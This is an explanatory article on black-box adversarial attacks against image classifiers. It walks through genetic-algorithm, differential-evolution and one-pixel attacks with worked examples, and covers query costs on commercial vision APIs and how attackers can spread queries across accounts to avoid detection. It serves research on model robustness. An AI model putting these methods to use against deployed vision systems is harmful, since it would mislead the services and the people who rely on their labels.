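# Black-box adversarial attacks on image classifiers with genetic algorithms and textured patches

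## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and attacks by query

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the classifier's weights or gradients. Most black-box attackers query the classifier repeatedly, using its output for each image to decide which image to send next. Genetic algorithms and other evolutionary searches suit this setting well because they need only a way to tell better attempts from worse ones. Researchers have used them to find both faint changes spread over a whole image and small visible patches, some of them textured, that cover part of it.

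Adversarial examples are older than modern image recognition. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces them to work in 2004 on the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two research groups independently showed how to construct them with gradients, and one did so for deep networks that classify images. Both methods needed full access to the model.

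### The attacker's problem

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The Inception-v3 network, a frequent target of attacks, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. A classifier is a function f that turns such a list, x, into K probabilities that add up to 1, one for each class. It returns the class with the highest probability as the label. Most of the experiments use ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, or CIFAR-10, which has images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes.

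The attacker starts from an image x that the classifier labels correctly as y, and looks for a perturbation δ to add to it. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, state the problem in its usual form:

x′ = x + δ, where the size of δ is at most R, and the top class of f(x′) is wrong.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the top class is anything other than y. A targeted attack succeeds only if the top class is a class t that the attacker chose beforehand. This is much harder, since on ImageNet it leaves one acceptable outcome instead of 999.

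Knowing only whether an attempt succeeded doesn't tell an attacker how close a failed attempt came, so attackers who can see probabilities use a margin instead. For an untargeted attack, this is the probability of the true class minus that of the most probable other class. If a classifier gives a photograph of a dog 0.70 for "dog" and 0.20 for "wolf", the margin is 0.50. A change that brings the two to 0.55 and 0.35 leaves the label the same but cuts the margin to 0.20, so the attacker knows to continue that way. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on defending against such attacks, counts an attack as successful if the margin falls below zero before the queries run out.

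The limit R is meant to ensure that the altered image still shows what the original did. There are three common ways to measure the size of a change. Suppose the attacker changes an image of four grey pixels from (0.50, 0.20, 0.80, 0.40) to (0.53, 0.20, 0.76, 0.40).

- The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value, here 0.04.
- The L2 size is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
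- The L0 size is the number of pixels that changed at all, here 2.

An L-infinity limit of 0.05 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced an attack by genetic algorithm, reports that the organisers of a 2017 competition set limits between 4 and 16 steps, or 0.02 to 0.06. An L0 limit lets the attacker change only a few pixels, but those pixels may take any value.

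### What a gradient gives the attacker

An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient of the classifier's loss (a number that grows as the classifier gets the image more wrong) with respect to the image. From one gradient, the attacker learns whether raising each of the image's 268,203 values would raise or lower the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this in a single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method: x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient). Every value moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent repeats the move in smaller steps of size α, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the image back inside the limit whenever a step leaves it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted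 this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together, so they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

Goodfellow and his co-authors also explained why such small steps suffice. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, nudges of size ε that all push the output the same way change it by ε · m · n, so the total effect grows with n even though each nudge stays tiny. Random nudges mostly cancel out. If the weights are all the same size, n random nudges typically move the output only √n times as far as one nudge does, so for an image with 268,203 values, aligned nudges have about 500 times the effect of random ones. In their 2014 tests, the one-step attack with ε at 0.25 made a small neural network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits. Training on such examples,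 known as adversarial training, lowered the figure to 17.9%. It is still among the few remedies that NIST listed in 2025 as having held up.

Without the weights, the attacker does not know whether to raise or lower each value in the image. The attacker can find out by raising and lowering one value at a time and watching the probabilities, but this takes two queries per value. Alzantot and colleagues put the number of queries for a single step on Inception-v3 at 536,406. Query attacks differ mainly in how they avoid needing this many queries.

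### Levels of access

| What the attacker has | What a query returns | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Everything; queries are no constraint | White-box attack |
| Queries with scores | Class probabilities | Score-based attack |
| Queries with labels | The top predicted class | Label-only attack, also called decision-based or hard-label |
| No queries to the target | Nothing | Transfer attack |

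Real systems often don't match any one row of the table exactly. An attacker may know a network's architecture but not its weights, which NIST calls "gray-box". A service may also return scores for only a few top classes. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on Google's Cloud Vision service, which gave confidence scores for a varying number of classes. The scores did not add up to one. In the same period, Google Photos showed labels without scores.

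The same paper measured how the attack's success rate and query count change as the attacker sees less of the classifier's output. Every test was a targeted attack on Inception-v3 within an L-infinity limit of 0.05. With all the probabilities visible, the 2018 attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and took a median of 11,550 queries. When the attacker could see only the top class and its probability, success fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624. With only the top label visible, the attack succeeded on 90% of a smaller sample of 100 images, and the median was 2.7 million. Much of the increase arises because the attacker has to estimate a score by adding random noise to a candidate image many times and counting how often the classifier still returns the target label. Each rough estimate therefore takes a whole batch of queries.

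The number of queries an attack needs has since fallen sharply. NIST wrote in 2025 that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000, but it did not separate targeted from untargeted attacks, whose query counts should not be compared directly.

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box attack on a second model, the surrogate, whose weights the attacker has, and then tries the resulting image on the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses the strict version, in which the attacker never queries the target while building the attack. In looser versions, the attacker first queries the target to train an imitation of it. Either way, the attack may fail on the target, and Ilyas and colleagues noted that targeted attacks are especially likely to fail when transferred. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) point out in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels'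 Temporality* that the surrogate's training data must also closely resemble the target's.

### Why queries are the cost that matters

Commercial services charge by the image. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues reported that Clarifai charged $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after a free allowance, so an attack of a million queries would cost $2,400. In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* listed label detection at $1.50 per 1,000 images after the first 1,000 each month. Google Cloud also limits label detection to 1,800 requests a minute. If the 2018 attacks needed as many queries on Google Cloud as they did on Inception-v3, and each request contained one image, the score-based attack would cost about $16 and take six and a half minutes for one image. The label-only attack would cost about $4,050 and take 25 hours.

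The cost of queries does little to deter a determined attacker with one valuable image. It matters more to someone who wants to attack thousands of images, and to researchers, who face the same cost when they test a model's robustness.

Detection may be the harder limit on query attacks. The images in an attack are nearly identical, and label-only attacks can need tens of thousands of them. A provider that records past queries can look for runs of similar images and ban the accounts that sent them, though a shorter attack leaves less evidence. Lee and colleagues note that ordinary traffic can also contain similar images, such as successive frames from a security camera, and that an attacker can spread queries over several accounts.

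### Patches

All of the above assumes that the attacker wants the change to go unnoticed. An adversarial patch drops that aim and confines the change to one region, where the attacker may replace pixels entirely. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*, write the patched image as

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · patch.

The mask M is 1 at each pixel the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. For the four grey pixels from before, a mask of (0, 0, 1, 1) and patch values of 0.10 and 0.95 in the last two places give (0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.95). The third pixel changes by 0.70, many times any commonly used L-infinity limit. The attacker tries to keep the number of ones in M small. The search therefore covers the patch's position, shape and contents.

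In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used a white-box attack to make a patch that was meant to work on any picture. They pasted the patch onto many different training images, each time at a random place, scale and rotation, and used gradients to adjust its pixels to raise the average log-probability of a chosen class. Because the background kept changing, the patch could not depend on it. In their best-known demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed a printed sticker of the patch on the table, the network labelled the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

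They also trained a version of the patch on four ImageNet networks together and tested it on a fifth that was not used in training. It worked, and far better than a photograph of a real toaster pasted in the same way. But an attack that has to work on an unseen model, on any image and at any place in it, needs a much larger patch than an untargeted white-box attack on a single image. On a third-party phone app, the printed patch had some effect only when it filled a significant part of the view.

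Brown and colleagues suspected that their patch works because a classifier must assign one label to a photograph that may contain several objects. The classifier therefore learns to detect the most salient object, and a patch can be more salient than any real one. They did not test this explanation. Later white-box work added a search for the best patch position, and other groups built patches using only queries. In 2023, Chen and colleagues extended these query-based patches to attackers who see only the label.

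### How researchers count success, queries and area

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack reaches its goal within its limits. Researchers normally leave out images that the classifier already gets wrong. In a targeted attack, a wrong class other than the target counts as a failure. The rate also depends on the query limit. Ilyas and colleagues allowed their score-based attack up to a million queries per image, and a limit of 10,000 would have cut off more than half of the runs.

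A query is one image sent to the classifier and one answer received, so a batch of 50 images counts as 50 queries. Papers usually report the median number of queries, and many, including *GenAttack*, calculate it over successful attacks only, which can make a less successful attack look more efficient. Suppose one attack fools all of 100 images with a median of 10,000 queries, while another fools only the 40 easiest with a median of 2,000. The second appears to need a fifth as many queries, but the first may have needed just as few on those 40. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of comparing searches that avoid this problem. One gives every method the same query limit and compares the results, and the other sets a target result and compares how many queries each method used to reach it. Because evolutionary search is partly random,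 a careful comparison also repeats the run and reports the spread.

Patch area is the percentage of the image's pixels that the patch covers. A 50 by 50 pixel patch on a 224 by 224 pixel image covers 5.0%. Area is easy to confuse with width, but a square patch one tenth as wide as a square image covers only 1% of it. A patch's success rate is hard to interpret without its area, so Brown and colleagues tested each patch size separately on 400 images and plotted success rate against area.

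### The vocabulary of evolutionary search

An evolutionary search improves a set of candidate solutions, called the population, over rounds called generations, without requiring a gradient. The search ranks each candidate by a number called its fitness. In a score-based attack, the fitness can be the negative of the margin, so that candidates closer to fooling the classifier rank higher. In the general scheme described by Dong and colleagues, the search selects fitter candidates as parents, varies them to produce offspring, and then selects which of the old and new candidates survive.

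The main families differ in how they vary the candidates. A genetic algorithm mixes parts of two parents (crossover) and then makes small random changes (mutation). Differential evolution adds the difference between two candidates to a third. An evolution strategy draws candidates from a probability distribution and shifts the distribution toward the better ones. Random search, a close relative, works on a single candidate instead of a population. It changes the candidate at random and keeps the change if the result is better.

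Every new candidate requires a query, because the attacker can only learn its fitness by querying the classifier. A population of 50 that runs for 200 generations, with all 50 replaced each time, uses 10,000 queries. A larger population explores more widely and may need fewer generations, but each generation uses more queries. If the classifier returns only labels, the attacker can't use them to rank a hundred candidates that are all labelled "dog", and has to measure something else, such as the area of a patch that already works.

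## How a genetic algorithm finds an adversarial image

Alzantot and colleagues introduced GenAttack in 2018 as a score-based attack that aims for a chosen class t within an L-infinity limit R. GenAttack makes no attempt to estimate the gradient. It keeps a population of N altered copies of the image and repeats four steps in every generation:

1. Query the classifier with each new copy and compute its fitness.
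2. If the classifier labels the fittest copy as t, stop and return that copy.
3. Otherwise, carry the fittest copy over to the next generation unchanged.
4. Fill the other N − 1 places with children. To make a child, pick two parents, mix their values, add random noise to some of the values, and clip any value that lies more than R from the original.

### The first population and its fitness

The search makes each member of the first population by adding a separate random number between −R and R to every value in the original image. The code that Alzantot and colleagues released adds noise to only a small fraction of the values. Because random changes mostly cancel out, none of the first members is likely to come close to the target class, but they only have to differ enough for some to score better than others.

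The fitness of a candidate x compares the target's probability with the total for all other classes:

F(x) = log f(x)ₜ − log Σ f(x)꜀, where the sum runs over every class c except t.

Alzantot and colleagues included the second term to reward lower probabilities for the other classes. But the probabilities add up to 1, so if the target has probability p, the others total 1 − p, and the formula reduces to log(p / (1 − p)). This increases with p, so it ranks the candidates exactly as p would.

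The logarithm changes the spacing between fitness values. Raising the target's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 adds about 0.7 to the fitness, and so does raising it from 0.01 to 0.02. On the plain probability scale, the first improvement would count for a tenth as much as the second. This matters early in an attack, when a randomly chosen target class has a tiny probability and the search has to select for very small gains.

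For classifiers that give randomised answers, the same paper used a different second term, the logarithm of the probability of the most probable other class. This version does contain extra information, because it rewards a candidate for lowering that class's probability even if the target's probability stays the same.

With the standard formula, the fitness is negative while the attack runs. It would be positive only if p were above 0.5, but t would then be the top class and the search would already have stopped. The negative sign affects crossover, as described below.

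### Selecting parents

GenAttack turns the fitness values into selection probabilities with the softmax function. The chance of picking member i is

exp(Fᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(Fⱼ / τ),

where the sum runs over the whole population and τ is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the choice on the fittest members, and a high one spreads it out.

This example uses the image of four grey pixels from the previous section, (0.50, 0.20, 0.80, 0.40), with a limit R of 0.05 and a population of four.

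| Member | Perturbation | Target's probability | Fitness | Chance at τ = 1 | Chance at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (+0.01, −0.04, +0.03, −0.02) | 0.0025 | −6 | 0.03 | below 0.0001 |
| B | (−0.03, +0.02, −0.01, +0.05) | 0.0067 | −5 | 0.09 | below 0.0001 |
| C | (+0.04, −0.01, −0.05, 0.00) | 0.018 | −4 | 0.24 | below 0.0001 |
| D | (−0.02, +0.03, +0.05, −0.04) | 0.047 | −3 | 0.64 | above 0.9999 |

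At temperature 1, the search raises e to the power of each fitness, which gives 0.0025, 0.0067, 0.0183 and 0.0498, and divides each result by their sum, 0.0773. When target probabilities are this small, the search picks a member with twice the target probability of another about twice as often at temperature 1, and about 1,000 times as often at temperature 0.1.

The released code uses 0.1 by default. With the four members above, D would be both parents of nearly every child. But members of a real population are closely related, and their fitness may differ by far less than 1. If two members differ in fitness by 0.1, the search picks the fitter one only 2.7 times as often as the other.

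Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.genetic_attack* (2019) is a separate implementation of GenAttack that leaves out the logarithms. Its fitness is p − (1 − p), and its default temperature is 0.3. For the same four members, these settings give selection chances of 0.22, 0.23, 0.25 and 0.30. The search would select D only slightly more often than A, although the classifier gives D 19 times A's probability for the target class.

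Selection is random, so even the fittest member may produce no children. Copying it into the next generation guards against losing it, and Alzantot and colleagues found this step important. The copying also ensures that the best fitness never falls, as long as the classifier always gives the same answer to the same image.

### Crossover, mutation and clipping

Suppose the search uses temperature 1 and draws D and C as the parents of the first child. The child takes each value in its image from either D or C. In the released code, the chance of taking D's value is D's share of the two selection probabilities, 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.24) = 0.73. The code chooses a parent separately for each colour value, so a pixel in a colour image can get its red from one parent and its blue from the other.

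If the child gets its first, second and fourth values from D and its third from C, its perturbation is (−0.02, +0.03, −0.05, −0.04).

The algorithm then mutates the perturbation by adding random noise between −αR and αR to each value with probability ρ, where α is the mutation range. If ρ is 0.5 and α is 0.4, about half of the values change, each by up to αR = 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. If the second value gains 0.01 and the fourth loses 0.02, the perturbation becomes (−0.02, +0.04, −0.05, −0.06).

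The last value is now outside the limit, so the search clips it to −0.05. Adding the perturbation to the original gives the finished child, (0.48, 0.24, 0.75, 0.35). The search makes two more children in the same way, and all three join D in the next generation, which requires three queries in total.

In this example, the search draws D as both parents 41% of the time. Crossover then changes nothing, and the child is D with some mutations. The more often this happens, the more GenAttack resembles a random search that tries several changes to its best image at once.

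The released code differs slightly in that it clips each image before sending it to the classifier but stores the perturbation unclipped. A stored value can therefore go past the limit, and the pixel then stays at the limit until later mutations bring the value back within range.

There is a more serious difference between the paper and the code. Alzantot and colleagues print the following formula for the share of values that a child takes from its first parent:

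p = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

This formula favours the fitter parent if both fitness values are positive, but during a GenAttack run both are negative. For D and A, with fitness −3 and −6, the formula gives D a share of −3 / −9 = 1/3, so A, the weaker parent, supplies two thirds of the child.

The released code uses the selection probabilities instead. At temperature 1, it takes about 95% of the values from D in a cross with A, and Huawei's version weights the parents the same way. The published results presumably come from the code's rule, but someone who rebuilt the attack from the paper alone would get a crossover that favours the worse parent throughout the run.

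Methods that only compare candidates avoid this kind of error. *A Black-box Attack on Neural Networks Based on Swarm Evolutionary Algorithm* (2019) selects parents by tournament, taking the fittest of a few members, so the sign and scale of the fitness don't matter. Its crossover draws each value independently. The paper argues that this suits images because a candidate has so many values, and independent draws produce more new combinations than swapping one or two long stretches.

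### Why the population has only six members

Genetic algorithms often use populations of dozens or hundreds. Because each new member requires a query, Alzantot and colleagues tried several population sizes on 20 images and recorded the mean numbers of queries and generations. They chose six as a reasonable compromise between the two.

The search already knows the fitness of the member that it carried over, so a population of six needs only five queries per generation after the first. The total is

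queries = generations × (N − 1) + 1.

A population of 51 would need 50 queries per generation, compared with five for a population of six. It would have to succeed in a tenth as many generations to use the same number of queries. Huawei's program counts all six members in every generation, so it reports about 20% more queries for the same search.

The instructions Alzantot published with the code give different settings for each dataset. MNIST, the smallest, consists of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. In the table, "basic" means the algorithm as described so far, and "improved" means the same algorithm with two additions, which the next part explains.

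| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, basic | ImageNet, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity limit R | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Population N | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Mutation probability ρ | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.005 | falls from 0.5, minimum 0.10 |
| Mutation range α | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | falls from 0.4, minimum 0.15 |
| Values in the perturbation | 784 | 3,072 | 268,203 | 27,648 |
| Most generations allowed | 10,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 |

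### Coarser noise and a falling mutation rate

The basic algorithm works on ImageNet, but slowly, because it has to set 268,203 values. Alzantot and colleagues made two additions to speed it up.

The first is to evolve the noise at a lower resolution. Each member of the population holds a grid of 96 by 96 pixels in three colours, or 27,648 values, about a tenth of the number at full resolution. Before each query, the program enlarges the grid to 299 by 299 pixels by bilinear resizing, which sets each pixel to a weighted average of the four nearest grid values. If two neighbouring grid values are 0.00 and +0.03, the pixels between them get values such as +0.01 and +0.02. Selection, crossover and mutation all act on the small grid.

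A rough calculation suggests why this helps. In the linear model from the previous section, a random change to the full image typically has about 1/518 of the effect of a perfectly aligned one. On the small grid, the fraction is about 1/166, roughly three times as large. The real gain is likely to be smaller because neighbouring pixels now have to move together, even where the classifier responds to them in opposite ways.

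The second addition makes mutation gentler as the search slows down. The program counts plateaus, which are long runs of generations without improvement. After k plateaus, it sets

ρ = max(ρₘᵢₙ, 0.5 × 0.9ᵏ)

α = max(αₘᵢₙ, 0.4 × 0.9ᵏ).

On ImageNet the minimum values are 0.10 for ρ and 0.15 for α. At the start, mutation changes about half of the grid values by up to 0.02 each, or five of the 255 brightness steps. After five plateaus, it changes about 30% of them by up to 0.012. Large changes help the search explore at first, but once a candidate has many useful values, a large change is more likely to spoil some of them than to improve the candidate overall.

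The released code counts a plateau after just over 300 generations without progress if the gap between the target's probability and the top class's is 0.40 or more, and after just over 100 if the gap is smaller. The mutation range reaches its minimum after ten plateaus and the mutation probability after 16. Since 16 plateaus take at least 1,600 generations, many successful attacks probably finish before the mutation probability reaches its minimum. The code also mutates every value in the first ten generations, which makes up for its sparse start.

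### What the two additions gained

Alzantot and colleagues compared the two versions in targeted attacks on Inception-v3, using 100 randomly chosen ImageNet images and an L-infinity limit of 0.05. Both versions succeeded on every image. The basic algorithm needed a median of 97,493 queries, 8.8 times as many as the improved one, which needed 11,081. At five queries per generation, these medians correspond to about 19,498 and 2,216 generations.

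Alzantot's instructions include one example image, a squirrel that the attack causes the classifier to label "parking meter". The basic version of the attack took 74,171 queries over 14,834 generations, and the improved version took 11,696 queries over 2,339 generations.

The comparison removes both additions at once, so it cannot separate their effects. In another test, the attack needed fewer queries with the falling mutation rate than with any of the fixed rates tested, so at least part of the gain comes from the falling rate. It is harder to say how much comes from the coarser grid.

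Even the improved search advances in very small steps. If the target class starts with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the fitness starts at about −11.5 and must rise to around 0 for the attack to succeed. Over 2,216 generations, the average gain is 0.005 per generation.

At the time, 11,081 queries was a large improvement. Alzantot and colleagues calculated that ZOO, an earlier attack that estimates gradients from queries, needed 237 times as many on the same network. Query counts have fallen much further since.

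### POBA-GA: making the perturbation smaller

GenAttack treats every perturbation within the limit as equally acceptable and stops at the first success. Chen, Su and colleagues (2019), in *POBA-GA*, wanted the perturbation to be as small as possible, so their search continues after it has fooled the classifier. Most of their attacks are untargeted. Until a candidate succeeds, its fitness is the negative of the margin, and the size of its perturbation doesn't count. Once it succeeds, the fitness becomes

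F = p₁ − p₀ − w · Z / Zₘₐₓ.

Here p₁ is the probability of the wrong class that now ranks first, p₀ is the probability of the true class, and Z is the size of the perturbation. Zₘₐₓ is the largest Z in the population when the attack first succeeds. The weight w, usually 3, sets how much size counts in the search.

Suppose the classifier gives one candidate 0.90 for the wrong class and 0.05 for the true class, and this candidate has the largest perturbation in the population. Its fitness is 0.85 − 3 = −2.15. A second candidate gets 0.50 for the wrong class and 0.40 for the true class, but its perturbation is half as large, so its fitness is 0.10 − 1.5 = −1.40. The second candidate ranks higher even though it only just fools the classifier.

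Ignoring size at first makes sense because there is not yet a successful attack to shrink. But the formula as printed applies the size penalty only to candidates that succeed. A candidate that narrowly fails, with a fitness of −0.10, would therefore outrank both of the successful candidates above. The search would need another rule to prevent this, such as applying the penalty to the whole population after the first success.

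The size measure Z is also new. It passes the change at each pixel through an S-shaped curve and adds up the results. With the settings that Chen, Su and colleagues use during the search, a change of 0.1 contributes 0.14, a change of 0.2 contributes 0.45 and a change of 0.4 contributes 0.91. The curve is steepest around 0.2, so the search gains most by reducing changes of about that size. In a test on the network VGG19, a search that used Z ended with perturbations about 25% smaller than a search that used L2, even when measured by L2. Each search used 5,000 queries, and both succeeded on 96% of images.

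The genetic operators differ from GenAttack's too:

- **Selection** gives each candidate a chance equal to its fitness divided by the population's total. The authors illustrate this with six positive values. Before the first success, however, every fitness is negative, and the rule has the same fault as GenAttack's printed crossover formula. Of two candidates with −0.8 and −0.2, it would pick the worse one 80% of the time.
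- **Crossover** produces two children from each pair of parents, and each child receives the pixels that the other did not. It swaps whole pixels, with all three colours together.
- **Mutation** multiplies a few values of the perturbation by random numbers between 0 and 2. This can shrink a change or double it, but it cannot reverse its direction or create a change where there was none.
- **Survival** pools parents and children and keeps the fittest. This protects good candidates even if the selection rule passes them over.

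Mutation only rescales what is already there, so the search depends heavily on the variety of its first population. Chen, Su and colleagues create that variety by changing the strength of the starting noise and the number and size of the noisy spots. One passage in their paper also describes seeding the population with the results of seven other methods, most of them white-box attacks, but the printed algorithm starts only from random noise.

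In the 2019 tests on 250 ImageNet images, POBA-GA succeeded on 96% of images against VGG19, 98% against ResNet50 and 95% against Inception-v3. It first fooled each network after an average of 471 to 536 queries, or about ten generations of 50 children. It then used another 3,100 to 3,250 queries to reduce the perturbation. A longer run with 54,000 queries and a weight of 10 reduced the L2 size to about a twentieth of the usual result, but the classifier was less confident in the wrong label.

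These query counts are much lower than GenAttack's mainly because the task is easier. The attacks are untargeted, and POBA-GA has no fixed L-infinity limit, so only the size of the starting noise and the penalty in the fitness function limit the perturbation. In a smaller targeted test with 50 images, success fell to 80–84%.

Chen, Su and colleagues also tried POBA-GA as a label-only attack, estimating each candidate's probabilities from the labels of 100 noisy copies. Success on VGG19 fell from 98% to 73%, and the average number of queries before the first success rose from 536 to 6,276. This is about a 12-fold increase, although they describe it as about 100-fold. At 100 queries per candidate, 6,276 queries can test only 63 candidates, or little more than one generation. Many of the successes therefore probably came mostly from the starting noise rather than from evolution.

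### The microbial genetic algorithm

*An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (2022) combines features of both attacks. It keeps GenAttack's fixed L-infinity limit and adds a penalty to the fitness based on the perturbation's L2 size. Its crossover treats the image as one list and swaps all the values between two random positions, which keeps neighbouring values together. In the paper's tests, this worked better than cutting the list at a single point. The first population also starts at the edge of the permitted range instead of at random points inside it.

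*MGAAttack* (2020) had already gone further by setting every value of the perturbation to the limit, either +R or −R. This makes the attack a discrete problem in which the search only has to choose the signs. The restriction does not weaken the attack on a linear model, because the strongest perturbation there pushes every value to the limit. The fast gradient sign method relies on the same fact.

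MGAAttack also combines a score-based attack with a transfer attack. It starts with adversarial images made on a surrogate model and queries the target only to improve them. It searches with the microbial genetic algorithm, a stripped-down method that Inman Harvey described in 2009.

*Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) describes the steps of the same algorithm, which it uses in a later attack called QuScore. The search picks two members of the population at random. The fitter one, the winner, stays unchanged. A child takes each value from the winner with probability 0.7 and from the loser otherwise, and mutation then reverses the sign of each value with probability 0.0001. If the child doesn't fool the classifier, it replaces the loser, and the search picks another pair.

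Each round produces one child and so needs one query, compared with five per generation in GenAttack. The search only checks which of two members is fitter, so it has no temperature to set and the sign of the fitness doesn't matter. It also needs no special rule to protect the best member, which wins every comparison and so is never replaced.

In 2020, MGAAttack fooled VGG19 on more than 99.9% of ImageNet images with 16 queries in untargeted attacks. GenAttack's figure of 11,081 queries isn't directly comparable because it was for targeted attacks on a different network. MGAAttack also requires a suitable surrogate model, and the attacker runs much of the attack on it before sending the first query.

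QuScore's results suggest how much of the reduction in queries can come from the surrogate. QuScore is also designed to leave almost unchanged the heat map that shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier. In the 2023 tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a limit of 8 brightness steps, it succeeded on 95% to 100% of the images, depending on the networks. The average number of queries ranged from 158 to 480, but the median was always five.

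Five is also the size of QuScore's population, so for at least half of the images, one of the starting images from the surrogate already fooled the target and the genetic algorithm never had to produce a child. The rest took many more queries. With ResNet as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, one test averaged 438 queries per image, so the rest must have averaged at least 870.

The search method may explain some of this difference. All five starting images come from attacks on the same surrogate, so they may share many wrong signs. Crossover cannot correct a sign that both parents have wrong. Only mutation can, and at a rate of 1 in 10,000 it reverses about 27 of the 268,203 values in each child.

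## Differential evolution, evolution strategies and compact encodings

Genetic algorithms such as GenAttack find new values by adding plain random noise. Differential evolution instead bases the size and direction of each change on differences between members of the population. Evolution strategies adjust the size of their changes during the search, and some also learn which values should change together.

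### Differential evolution

Storn and Price (1997), in *Differential Evolution*, introduced a way to minimise functions that have no usable gradient. For each member of the population, the search picks three members a, b and c at random and makes a child:

child = a + s · (b − c)

The scale s is a fixed number such as 0.5. The child then competes only with its parent, and the fitter of the two survives.

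This rule adjusts its own step size. Early on, the members lie far apart, so b − c is large and the search takes big steps. As the members gather around good solutions, the differences shrink and the steps get smaller. Since a child can replace only its own parent, one very fit member can't fill the next generation with its offspring, and the search can explore several separate regions for longer. This suits problems with few numbers to set and many unconnected good solutions. DevoPatch, a label-only patch attack, also uses differential evolution.

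### The one-pixel attack

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, used differential evolution to change an image's label by changing one pixel. Each candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values. Suppose the search draws these three candidates:

- a = (10, 12, 200, 40, 90)
- b = (18, 8, 240, 100, 30)
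- c = (12, 14, 180, 60, 110)

Half of b − c is (3, −3, 30, 20, −40), and adding this to a gives the child (13, 9, 230, 60, 50). The child's pixel is slightly redder than a's, three columns to the right and three rows away.

Su and colleagues print the formula with a plus sign (b + c). In this example, that would give a red value of 410, above the maximum of 255. The children's coordinates would also be about twice as large as their parents' on average, so many would fall outside the image. Their results presumably come from the standard formula.

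The attack uses a population of 400, runs for at most 100 generations and has no crossover. In targeted attacks, the fitness is the target's probability. On ImageNet, the attack was untargeted and tried to lower the true class's probability. The 2017 success rates were:

| Network | Images | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | 68.7% | 19.8% |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | 72.9% | 23.2% |
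| VGG16 | CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | 63.5% | 17.1% |
| AllConv | CIFAR-10, standard test set | 22.6% | 3.6% |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10, standard test set | 35.2% | 4.9% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10, standard test set | 31.4% | 6.0% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 16.0% | not tested |

The rates on the standard test set are the better guide. The Kaggle version contains blurred, rotated and otherwise damaged images, and Su and colleagues included images that the network had already misclassified, treating its prediction as the true label. They also counted an untargeted success on the Kaggle images if any of nine targeted attacks worked. On the standard test set, this method gave nearly the same rates as a true untargeted attack, so it matters little.

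The attack needed many queries to change so little of the image, averaging 12,400 to 20,000 on the Kaggle images and 25,600 on ImageNet. The change was also large where it occurred, at 123 to 158 of the 255 brightness steps per colour. A follow-up, *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018), added distortion control to the fitness function and changed five pixels by an average of only 19 steps per colour.

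Random one-pixel changes did surprisingly well in the 2017 tests, fooling AllConv on 49.7% of the Kaggle images and VGG16 on 15.6%. It is hard to tell how much differential evolution added, because Su and colleagues describe 100 random tries per image but also say that both methods used the same number of evaluations (80,000).

A later test supports the ImageNet result. In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026) reran the attack on 1,000 images with a limit of 40,000 queries and fooled AlexNet on 15.4% of them. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the success rates were 7.1% against Inception-v3 and 11.1% against VGG-16.

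### Why more pixels cost more queries

Each extra pixel adds five numbers to the candidate. With 1,024 positions and 16.8 million colours to choose from, there are about 17 billion ways to change one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image and about 10³⁰ ways to change three. The best colour for one pixel may also depend on the others. Without crossover, the search changes all 15 numbers in every child, so a child that improves one pixel will often worsen another.

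Williams and Li (2022), in *Art-Attack*, measured how the number of pixels affects targeted attacks on three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 10,000 queries. One-pixel attacks succeeded 4% to 10% of the time, and the successful ones took an average of 550 to 805 queries. Three-pixel attacks succeeded 11% to 25% of the time, but the successful ones took an average of 2,777 to 3,616 queries. Using five pixels instead of three raised the success rate by less than three percentage points.

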